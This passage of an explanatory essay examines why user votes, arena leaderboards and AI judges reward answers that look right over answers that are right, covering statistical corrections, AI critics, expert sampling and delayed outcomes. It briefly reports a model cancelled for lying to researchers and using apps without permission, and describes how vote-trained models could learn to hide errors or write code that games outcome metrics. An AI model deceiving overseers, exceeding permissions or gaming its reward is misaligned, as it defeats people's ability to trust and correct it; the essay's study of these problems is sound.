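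OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so cancelling it was a real sacrifice. The decision fits the rule OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update that deception can block a release. It doesn't show that internal tests would also stop a popular model that makes more ordinary mistakes, such as giving a false date or leaving out a study, because these are less alarming than lying to researchers or using apps without permission.

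Business customers add another pressure because they have to deal with bugs in the code they use. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), citing *TIME*, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, and that Anthropic's Claude Code had become a leading tool for developers. Calcalist reported that Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's products, told staff to treat Anthropic's progress as a wake-up call and to win back developers and businesses.

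Like usage share, these sales are weak evidence that a model's answers are correct. Competition for business customers can also leave less time to check a model before release. OpenAI hoped GPT-5.2 would appeal to coding and business customers. Some employees asked for more time to improve the model before its release, but executives overruled them, according to the *Journal*.

### How much training depends on user ratings

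No major developer has published what share of its training depends on user ratings. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update list the kinds of reward it used but not their weights. The weights in Meta's experiment with hearts applied only to test versions of one chatbot. Cursor has explained in more detail than most companies how it trains its coding models on users' reactions, but not how much those reactions contribute relative to its other training.

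Even a published weight would be hard to interpret. Suppose that a developer adds a user reward with a weight of 0.1 to a main reward:

total reward = main reward + 0.1 × user reward

A small weight on user ratings can have a large effect on answers that the developer's other checks cannot assess. Suppose a developer adds a user reward, weighted at 0.1, to the main reward, and a user asks whether standing desks cure back pain. The checks behind the main reward barely distinguish a careful answer from an agreeable one, so the careful answer scores only 0.02 higher. The agreeable answer's user reward is 0.5 higher, which adds 0.05 after weighting, so the agreeable answer gets the higher total. If the same developer compares a program that passes its tests with one that fails them, the main reward might differ by 1, and the same user preference could not change the result.

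## Statistical corrections to user signals

An arena or developer can try to correct users' ratings after collecting them. The simplest corrections remove careless votes, so it helps to know how many of these votes it takes to distort a ranking.

### How many bad votes a ranking withstands

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took about 55,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena and treated them all as sincere. They replaced some of them with random votes, as if people had clicked without reading, and ranked the 64 models again. In a second test, the false votes all favoured one model, as a dishonest developer's would. They followed three models:

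| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 10% random votes | 10% votes for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 41 | 29 |

When 10% of votes were random, one model rose five places, another fell five and the third did not move. Random votes pull every win rate toward 50% but don't favour any model. A model that would have won 60% of votes wins 59%, so its lead shrinks from 70 Arena points to 63. On average, this should not change the order. The two models probably moved because many models in the middle of the table had similar scores, and with only about 1,800 votes per model, a little luck could reorder them. More votes would reduce this problem but wouldn't help against votes for one favoured model, because those all shift the scores in the same direction.

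Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the votes that matter most. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, they estimated how much each result contributes to the gap between two competitors, reversed the most influential one, and repeated this until a different competitor came first:

| Results | Total | Reversals that changed first place |
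|---|---|---|
| Votes from Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 3 |
| Votes on generated websites | 10,501 | 12 |
| Expert votes from MT-Bench, a set of test questions | 3,355 | 46 |
| Professional basketball games | 109,892 | 15 |

Reversing three of the crowd's votes was enough to change first place, while the much smaller set of expert votes, from MT-Bench, needed 46 reversals. First place is easy to change whenever the top two are close, and MT-Bench ranks only six models, which leaves more room between them. Basketball results, which don't depend on votes, were about as fragile as the crowd's votes, so the experts' care may not explain the difference.

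The expert votes and the Arena votes scored almost the same on a combined measure of robustness, at 0.662 and 0.656. The Arena data did slightly better on the two other parts of that measure, the stability of the whole ranking and of the confidence intervals. Changing a rank took 13 times as many changes on average when Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the two models' confidence intervals to separate. A few odd votes are therefore fairly unlikely to mislead readers who treat models with overlapping intervals as tied.

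Arenas can also filter out careless voters. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically unusual. A very strict filter would also remove sincere voters who disagree with others. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear instructions and unlimited time to rate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27.

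Filters also keep users who vote consistently but all miss the same fault. If most users prefer the tidy script because they don't consider how it handles blank email fields, their votes look normal.

### Style control

Style control tries to remove one thing that such voters have in common, a taste for certain presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced it to Chatbot Arena in August 2024, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They extended the Bradley-Terry formula, as Miroyan and colleagues later did for citations, with four features: length, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The formula becomes

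log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + γ₁ × Δ₁ + γ₂ × Δ₂ + γ₃ × Δ₃ + γ₄ × Δ₄

where a and b are the models' scores, each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature. For length, the difference is

Δ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

before a final rescaling. Twenty extra tokens count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) and for little between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). A computer fits the scores and the weights to the votes at the same time. The difference a − b then estimates how the vote would go if both answers had the same length and formatting.

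Length had by far the largest weight. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Arena has since extended the formula, and LMArena published the code behind it as an open-source package, Arena-Rank. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting the votes from those battles. According to Arena, these votes had two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the formulas for text, vision, search and documents.

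Correcting for position is easy to defend, because appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better. Correcting for length and formatting is harder to defend, because they can be part of what makes an answer good. Their effects also vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and it returned Search Arena to the plain Bradley-Terry formula while it studied the difference.

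### Quality that style control removes

Because each model has its own score, the weight for length depends on how a model's results change when its answers are longer or shorter than usual. If a model's longer scripts win more often because they handle blank email fields, the weight for length includes the value of handling those fields. When the formula compares this model with another that always writes thorough scripts, it deducts some of the credit the thorough model has earned.

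Li and colleagues acknowledged this problem, giving the example of a model that writes out its reasoning step by step, which could make an answer both longer and more accurate. They planned randomised trials to measure the effect of style separately.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows how a correction can penalise useful work. Users of the company's chat application occasionally compare the model they are using with another chosen at random. The resulting ranking corrects for length and formatting. It also corrects for loading time, because users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. The company suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought.

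But some models take longer because they do more reasoning before they answer. In direct comparisons, versions of Claude with extended thinking did better on difficult prompts than versions without it. When Scale AI corrected for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from joint second place to seventh, while the version without it fell only to fourth. The correction can't separate the effect of the wait on voters from the effect of a better answer.

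The French arena's results were ambiguous in the same way. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for presentation, many models changed position, but the ranking did not match tests of ability any more closely.

### Persuasion that style control misses

Style control can correct only for features that someone has measured. The first version didn't include tone, and newer models on Chatbot Arena were becoming more expressive. In 2025, Arena tested a version that also counted emoji and used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With these corrections, Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell on the leaderboard, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones.

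Tone can also be part of a good answer. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A correction that treats tone as a distraction would take away credit for doing what those users wanted.

Style control doesn't measure claims such as a script's note that it handles all edge cases. Arena could count these claims, but it would also have to check each script to separate the true claims, which are useful to the reader, from the harmful false ones. Training models on votes also creates new forms of persuasion, which style control can correct for only after someone notices them.

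How much style control helps depends on what the features capture. In the example of the two assistants, A, the more accurate one, trails by 60 points when users notice one error in ten. Subtracting B's advantage in appearance from the log-odds gives:

| Share of B's advantage in appearance that the features capture | A's lead in Arena points |
|---|---|
| None | −60 |
| Half | −24 |
| All | +11 |

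Perfect style control would put A only slightly ahead of B. If the two assistants looked alike and users noticed every error, A would lead by 70 points. Style control can remove the effect of presentation on votes, but it cannot add the votes A would have won if users had noticed B's mistakes.

### Weighting voters by reliability

Some users do notice those mistakes, so a site could count their votes more heavily. If it knew that a voter was right with probability q on yes-or-no questions, and voters made their errors independently, the best weight for that voter would be

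weight = ln(q / (1 − q))

A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one expert would outvote five ordinary users. It is difficult to find q, the probability that a voter is right, without knowing the right answers.

Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a solution in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They had medical records in mind, where several people may record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates the answers and the raters' error rates together:

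1. Guess the right answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater with these guesses to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of error, such as approving a broken script.
3. Estimate the right answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

This works well against people who click at random. They agree with everyone else only by chance, so they get high error rates in step 2 and no weight in step 3. The method is still in use, and Toloka's *DawidSkene* documents a version for crowdsourced labels.

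It fails when most raters miss the same fault. Suppose four ordinary users and an engineer each judge ten scripts. Three scripts work, four crash, and three run normally but delete customers without an email address:

| Scripts | Four users | Engineer | Majority's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that work | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| 4 that crash | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
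| 3 that delete customers | Works | Broken | Works | Broken |

In step 1, the majority approves the three scripts that delete customers. In step 2, the four users seem to have made no errors, while the engineer seems to have rejected three of six working scripts. Step 3 therefore gives more weight to the users' ratings than to the engineer's, and the same scripts are approved again. Nothing changes after that, so the engineer ends up with the worst record despite being the only person who was right about every script.

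A better first guess wouldn't solve the problem, because the wrong explanation fits the data better. With the best-fitting error rates for each explanation, these judgements are about 1.7 million times more probable if the engineer is unreliable than if the users are. The method assumes that raters err independently, in which case four people would be very unlikely to miss exactly the same three faults. The users all missed these faults because they are hard to see, which the method doesn't account for. Adding users with the same blind spot would increase the probability it assigns to the wrong answer.

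Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) brought the same idea to rankings in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each rater a reliability η and adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(the rater chooses A) = η × P(A is better) + (1 − η) × P(B is better)

where the two probabilities on the right come from the models' scores. A rater with η = 1 votes as the scores predict. A rater with η = 0.5 votes at random, so those votes have no effect on the ranking. Below 0.5, Crowd-BT concludes that the rater tends to choose the worse option and counts the votes in reverse.

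Crowd-BT could therefore clean up the random votes that Zhao and colleagues added, but it could make hidden errors worse. In the example of the two assistants, users who notice one error in ten choose B in 58.5% of votes, while experts who notice nine in ten choose B in 46.5%. If Crowd-BT considers the ordinary users fully reliable, the experts' reliability must satisfy

0.465 = η × 0.585 + (1 − η) × 0.415

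which gives η ≈ 0.29. Crowd-BT would then treat an expert's vote for A as evidence that B is better.

Arenas would also have trouble estimating each voter's reliability. Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to judge the same item, but most of Arena's battles have only one voter, the person who wrote the prompt. Crowd-BT works with one voter per battle because the same models appear in many battles, but it needs many votes from each person. About 60% of participants in Scale AI's ranking made three comparisons or fewer. Someone who votes at random has a one in eight chance of agreeing with the crowd three times in a row, so three votes reveal very little about their reliability.

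Weights would be safer if they came from questions with known answers, though somebody has to establish those answers first. By that measure, the engineer in the example would have a perfect record, and the four users would have missed three of the seven faults.

### Expert labels on a sample

Experts need to check only a sample of the votes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, combines a large set of easily obtained predictions with a small set of trusted labels. The method uses the trusted labels to estimate the predictions' average error, then subtracts that error from the result for the large set.

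Here, users' votes are the cheap predictions and expert labels are the trusted ones:

corrected share = users' share in the large set + (experts' share − users' share in the sample)

Suppose that 58% of 10,000 user votes favour model B over model A. If users' preferences were the only question, this would settle it, because the margin of error is about one percentage point. Experts then check another 400 pairs of answers, chosen at random from those that users have voted on. Users prefer B in 58% of these pairs and experts in only 47%. The corrected estimate is

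58% + (47% − 58%) = 47%

so B's apparent lead of 56 Arena points becomes a deficit of about 21. To see how certain this is, we also need to know how often experts and users disagree about individual pairs. Suppose they disagree on 31% of them. The variance of the corrected share is

0.58 × 0.42 / 10,000 + (0.31 − 0.11²) / 400 ≈ 0.00077

The first term is the uncertainty in the 10,000 votes. The second is the uncertainty in the correction, where 0.11 is the gap between 58% and 47%. The square root is about 2.8 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 5.4. The true share could therefore be between about 42% and 52%, so the result doesn't establish that either model leads.

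Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 400 pairs, so collecting a million more user votes would hardly reduce it. The experts' 400 judgements alone would give 47% with a margin of 4.9 points. Adding the 10,000 user votes made the estimate slightly less precise, because users and experts disagree so often that the correction adds more noise than the votes remove.

A refined version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the predictions a weight of its own:

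corrected share = experts' share + weight × (users' share in the large set − users' share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the users. The best weight here is about 0.38, which reduces the margin of error to 4.5 points. About 470 expert labels alone would give the same precision, so the 10,000 user votes add as much precision as roughly 70 expert labels. If the share stayed at 47%, experts would need to check about 900 pairs to show that A leads, compared with about 1,060 without the user votes.

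Users' votes help more when their correlation with expert labels, r, is stronger. With many votes, each expert label is worth about 1 / (1 − r²) expert labels used alone. In this case r is about 0.4, so each is worth about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.8, each would be worth nearly three.

The experts in the original Chatbot Arena study spent three to five minutes on each pair of answers. At that rate, 400 pairs take 20 to 33 hours, and long research reports would take far longer.

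The correction depends on the sample being random. If the experts chose the pairs that interested them most, they might check unusually difficult questions, and the gap they measured wouldn't apply to the rest. The correction also can't account for faults the experts miss. It applies only to the models in the sample, so a new version whose errors are harder to see would need new expert labels, even if it had the same name and the same kinds of users.

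### Corrected rankings in practice

*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applies this method to model rankings, but with users' votes as the trusted labels. It combines a small number of votes from Chatbot Arena with many AI-generated judgements, and uses the votes to estimate the AI judge's error and correct for it. This made the votes as informative as a sample up to 50% larger. By the formula above, a 50% gain requires a correlation of about 0.58 between the AI judge and the voters.

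In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024), Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues used the same approach to give each model a range of possible ranks instead of a single rank. The range has a chosen probability of containing the model's true rank according to human preferences.

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's score before people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of votes. For each new model, AutoEval takes real prompts from the site, generates the model's answers and uses the reward model in place of human voters. Arena trained one version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from real votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time.

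This predicts votes impressively well, but it doesn't show that the higher-scoring model was right more often. If voters miss an error, a reward model that accurately predicts their votes won't penalize it either. Arena also reports that its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading AI judges. Some of that advantage may come from understanding what makes an answer useful, and some from learning how voters like answers to look.

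To correct for errors that users don't notice, a ranking would have to treat votes as predictions and expert labels as the truth. No published ranking of AI models appears to do this. Arena's factuality ranking is meant for a similar purpose, but it adds fact checks at a fixed weight instead of estimating the error in the votes.

### Looking for surprisingly popular answers

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the right answer without experts, even when most people are wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

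Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because they know it is a large city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore receives more votes than people predicted, so the method chooses it. In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

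The method could also reveal a hidden bug. Suppose 20% of users call a script broken when it has a certain fault, and 3% call it broken when it doesn't. A user who isn't sure whether the script has the fault should predict that between 3% and 20% of users will call it broken. If it does have the fault, 20% will, so "broken" will be more popular than predicted.

For example, the 80% who missed the fault might predict that 8% of users will call the script broken, and the 20% who noticed it might predict 19%. The average prediction is

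0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 19% ≈ 10%

The actual share is twice that, so the method chooses "broken" even though four out of five users said the script works. Condorcet's theorem would not apply here because each user is more likely to be wrong than right.

This depends on several conditions:

- **The question must have a right answer.** "Does this script delete any customers it should keep?" has one, but "Which answer do you prefer?" doesn't.
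- **Some users must notice the fault.** The share who call a script broken has to be higher when it is broken than when it works. If nobody ever thinks of blank fields, the two shares are the same and predictions can't help.
- **Users who notice the fault must know that others will miss it.** If the 20% in the example thought it was obvious and predicted that more than 68% of users would see it, the average prediction would exceed 20% and the method would choose "works".
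- **Users who miss the fault must not expect too many objections.** If they predicted that 21% of users would call the script broken, the method would again choose the wrong answer.

The last condition may be a problem for AI-generated code. Respondents to Fawzy and colleagues' survey knew that such code has weaknesses, whether or not they could program. Users like these might predict many complaints about any script, including a good one. The method would then accept broken scripts because fewer people complained than expected.

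Arenas would also have to collect votes differently. Arena's voting buttons don't record predictions of how others will vote, and when only one person votes on a battle, there are no other votes to predict. A developer could show the same script to a hundred users and ask each for a vote and a prediction, but those users could instead spend the time testing the script on a list with blank email fields.

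## Giving raters better checks and waiting for outcomes

Statistical corrections can't recover errors that nobody noticed, but a site can make errors easier to notice before people vote. It could run a few tests on the script that deletes customers without an email address and show the results beside the code. A line such as "two customers without an email: expected 2, got 1" would reveal the fault even to someone who can't program. BigCodeArena let voters run the code, but voters had to think of testing a blank email field themselves. For the answer about standing desks, the site could show the passage behind each citation, so that the words "neck pain" appear next to a claim about back pain.

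Both kinds of help can miss faults. Cited passages cannot show raters the large trial that the answer left out. Tests catch only the faults their writer thought of, and passing them can make a faulty script look more trustworthy. A model that failed to handle the blank field in its script may also omit it from its tests, so the site should get the tests from another source and run the same ones on both programs.

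### Critics that point out faults

An AI critic can look for faults that no test covers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to point out errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of each altered program. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell which critiques had found them. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on their ratings.

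In one example, a user wanted a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that folders with similar names would pass the check, so the function would also open files in "/safedir-private". The task came from Perry and colleagues' study of insecure code.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone.

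CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist and more trivial problems. Reviewers working with it deleted many of these comments, so the teams raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, but more than people alone.

False alarms reduce the value of a critic. Suppose that users reject a wrong output with probability d, and a correct one with probability f because of a false alarm. If d and f are the same for both assistants, then

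A's approval − B's approval = (A's accuracy − B's accuracy) × (d − f)

If model A is right on 70% of tasks and model B on 50%, and users notice 10% of errors and never reject correct work, A's approval rate is 2 points higher than B's. A critic that helps users notice 60% of errors (d = 0.6) but leads them to reject 20% of correct work (f = 0.2) widens the gap to 8 points. If the critic raised f as much as d, the gap would stay at 2 points.

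McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some raters may have found its critiques hard to dismiss. But most of these tasks didn't involve code, so the result suggests that critics trained on bugs can find other errors too.

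The researchers didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted ratings would write better code. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but add new ones, and that consistent biases could make training worse. They also used mostly short programs, which are easier to review than an agent's changes across many files.

### Help that people trust too much

A rater who simply accepts the critic's verdict adds nothing to it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied how to avoid this at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked people to judge whether each was accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, and compared several ways of combining the two:

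| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The AI passed 280 sentences to people. It would have been right on 60.5% of these, and people without help were right on 71.3%. The overall result implies that people who saw the evidence were right on about 85%.

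When people saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation, they relied on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains extend beyond fact-checking. They used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including science exams, long texts and conversations in which somebody might be lying. On 191 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed people the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right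 but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

Splitting a question into smaller ones, and giving people the ones where the model's confidence was low, helped on some tasks. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that required a search, but it didn't rise on detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about rather than whether one person was deceiving the other.

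*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a better result from legal work, where reviewers decide whether a case meets the requirements for ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. Its bad advice led them into some errors they would have avoided alone, but they gained more from its good advice than they lost from the bad.

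This average gain does not guarantee a better ranking. If a critic misses the same faults as one of the models it reviews, it will help users notice the other models' errors but leave that model's errors hidden. Users would then catch a larger share of errors overall, but the site's ranking could still get worse.

### AI judges in place of users

Sites can also replace users with AI judges, which can check every answer and don't get tired. But AI judges tend to favour their own answers. In Arena's comparison, they chose them 70% more often than people did. At that rate, a model whose answers people chose in 30% of comparisons would choose its own answers in 51%, turning a deficit of about 150 Arena points into a small lead.

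When an AI judge disagrees with people, the judge could be right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that strong models may prefer their own answers because those answers are better, and that earlier studies couldn't test this because they used subjective tasks. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore compared nine judges with expert ratings of more than 5,000 answers. They still found bias toward a judge's own answers and those of related models.

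Self-preference bias seems to depend on how clear the criterion is. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no bias in four models revising texts to meet instructions that software could check. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied 20 judges and found that stronger ones often favoured themselves more. To reduce the bias, they propose dividing the judgement into separate parts. A site can also exclude judges from the same company as either model being compared.

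AI judges also respond to presentation. Guidance from Google lists length, formatting and answer order among the influences on their scores (Lagonsin, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, 2026). In a study by Microsoft and Yonsei University, GPT-4o often changed its choice when the researchers rewrote an answer as a comprehensive list (EconoTimes, *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, 2026). GPT-4o is an old model, so current judges may be more consistent.

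### Why judges trained on votes miss what voters miss

The judge behind Arena's AutoEval was trained to predict users' votes, which rewards ignoring errors that users miss. In the earlier training example, users who notice one error in ten give 54% of their votes to the faulty tidy script and 46% to the correct plain one. A judge that always picks the faulty script therefore predicts more votes correctly than one that always spots the fault and picks the correct script. Training on votes favours the first judge, even if the underlying model could have found the fault.

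AutoEval also speeds up selection because it can rank a model in under an hour. Arena suggests using it to shortlist the best models from a large pool before people test them. With weakly informed votes, choosing the best of 1,000 versions instead of 27 would raise the gain in appearance from about 2 standard deviations to 3.2, but the gain in correctness only from 0.2 to 0.3. Some of the winners might also score well because of mistakes by the judge that no voter would make.

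A judge trained on verified answers has less of this problem, and Jain's fact-checker was more accurate than the people it worked with. But many judgements have no answer to verify. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

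Before the discussions, researchers agreed on an estimated 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. Agreement was 68% among the revised judgements they were highly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and estimated agreement rose to 77%. Some of the improvement came from correcting mistakes, such as a misread proposal, and some from dropping the hard cases.

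The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs. Most models were near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also estimated that people had spent about ten minutes per proposal, and noted that Fable had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The people and Fable might both do better with more time. Still, general ability evidently doesn't make a model a good judge of work that nobody can test.

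### What a passed test is worth

For code, tests can replace some of these judgements. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares tests with the opinions of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests to check each solution. METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written solutions, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written the solutions.

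They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

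Some of the rejected code didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Other code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which makes code harder to maintain but not incorrect. Code that failed the tests was rarely acceptable. The maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found acceptable ones for only one problem. A failed test is therefore strong evidence against a solution, much stronger than a passed test is in its favor.

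METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. They had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after feedback. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The baseline also suggests that expert labels can be wrong. If all 47 human solutions were good, the maintainers' false-alarm rate f was 0.32. The gap between two models' approval rates would then be 68% of the gap in quality, even if the maintainers caught every bad solution. The better model would still have the higher approval rate, as long as the maintainers were equally strict with both.

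### Waiting for outcomes

Raters judge an output before anyone has relied on it. Later events can reveal faults that tests and experts missed. The waits in this table are rough estimates:

| Outcome | What it measures | Wait | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted changes | Faults serious enough for a team to undo the change | Days to weeks | Combine risky changes with useful ones, so that undoing them is costly |
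| Bug reports | Faults that people run into and can describe | Weeks to months | Suppress error messages or make reporting difficult |
| Code still present | Whether anyone found a reason to replace it | Months | Write tangled code that nobody dares to touch |
| Retracted claims | Claims that someone checked and withdrew | Weeks to years | Make claims too vague to disprove |
| Second rating after use | What the user learned by relying on the work | About a month | Ask only users who seem satisfied |

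If training rewards code that stays in a project, and tangled code stays longer, the model will learn to write tangled code even if it doesn't intend to. Training on several outcomes makes this less likely, since tangled code may survive for months but will probably attract bug reports.

The counts also need to be divided by the number of tasks. A model with 50 bug reports from 10,000 tasks has a lower rate than one with 10 reports from 1,000. Even a rate can mislead if one model's code runs in busy online shops and the other's in scripts that people use once. The count of reverted changes also depends on how many faults the team finds, as it did at the firm that doubled its output.

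A second rating is the easiest outcome to collect for research answers. A month after asking about standing desks, a user might have shown the answer to a physiotherapist who knew about the missing trial. But most users won't have learned anything new, and those who did may be more willing to respond to the survey. Developers should therefore ask users whether they used the answer and what they discovered, rather than whether they liked it.

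Outcomes that take weeks to appear are hard to use when releases are frequent. At its fastest, Cursor releases a new version of Composer every five hours, so a rating collected after 30 days would apply to a model 144 versions old. A developer could keep a few versions in use for longer and learn which early signals predicted their later problems. It could then use those signals to guide faster releases, checking regularly that they still predict the same problems.

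### A design that combines the checks

Suppose a company wants to know which of two versions of a coding assistant is right more often, and whether users notice the errors of both equally well. It could run the following study in about two months:

1. **Assign versions at random.** Over four weeks, the company sends 20,000 tasks to version A or B at random, without telling users which one they have. It includes only users who have agreed to let experts read their work.
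2. **Have experts check a sample.** Before looking at any ratings, the company draws 400 tasks per version at random. Experts who don't know the version try to break each program and record a verdict. Only then do they see an AI critic's comments, after which they may change the verdict. A second expert repeats a fifth of the checks, and the two discuss any disagreement. The company also mixes in 60 programs with known answers to measure the experts' own d and f.
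3. **Ask users again after 30 days.** The company shows each user the work and asks whether they used it and found anything wrong. It pays $20 to those in the expert sample who reply, because it can compare their answers with the experts' verdicts.

McAleese's reviewers took about 50 minutes per program. If experts take as long, cost $100 an hour, and 60% of the users in the sample reply, the budget is:

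| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First expert check | 800 × 50 minutes | $66,700 |
| Second expert check | 160 × 50 minutes | $13,300 |
| Programs with known answers | 60 × 50 minutes | $5,000 |
| Payments to users | 480 × $20 | $9,600 |
| Engineering and analysis | 200 hours | $20,000 |
| **Total** | | **$114,600** |

If A is right on 70% of tasks and B on 50%, the company could use the expert sample to measure the 20-point difference to within about 7 points. The sample would contain around 120 wrong programs from A, about 72 of them with later ratings, and around 200 from B, about 120 of them with later ratings. If users had noticed 40% of the faults by then, the company could estimate the detection rate to within about 11 points for A and 9 for B. A large difference between the two rates would be a sign that user ratings favour the version whose errors are harder to see.

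The company gets many more later ratings from the 20,000 tasks than experts could check, and it can use the expert-checked sample to judge how far to trust those ratings. Experts check sampled tasks whether or not the user replied, so the company can also see whether people who reply had worse results than people who don't.

The same design takes longer for long research reports. Jain's raters judged about 25 sentences an hour, so a report with 100 factual sentences would take four hours. Checking ten random sentences would take 24 minutes, but it wouldn't reveal that the report had left out a trial. To find such omissions, an expert could list the most important studies on the question before reading the report, then check whether it includes them.

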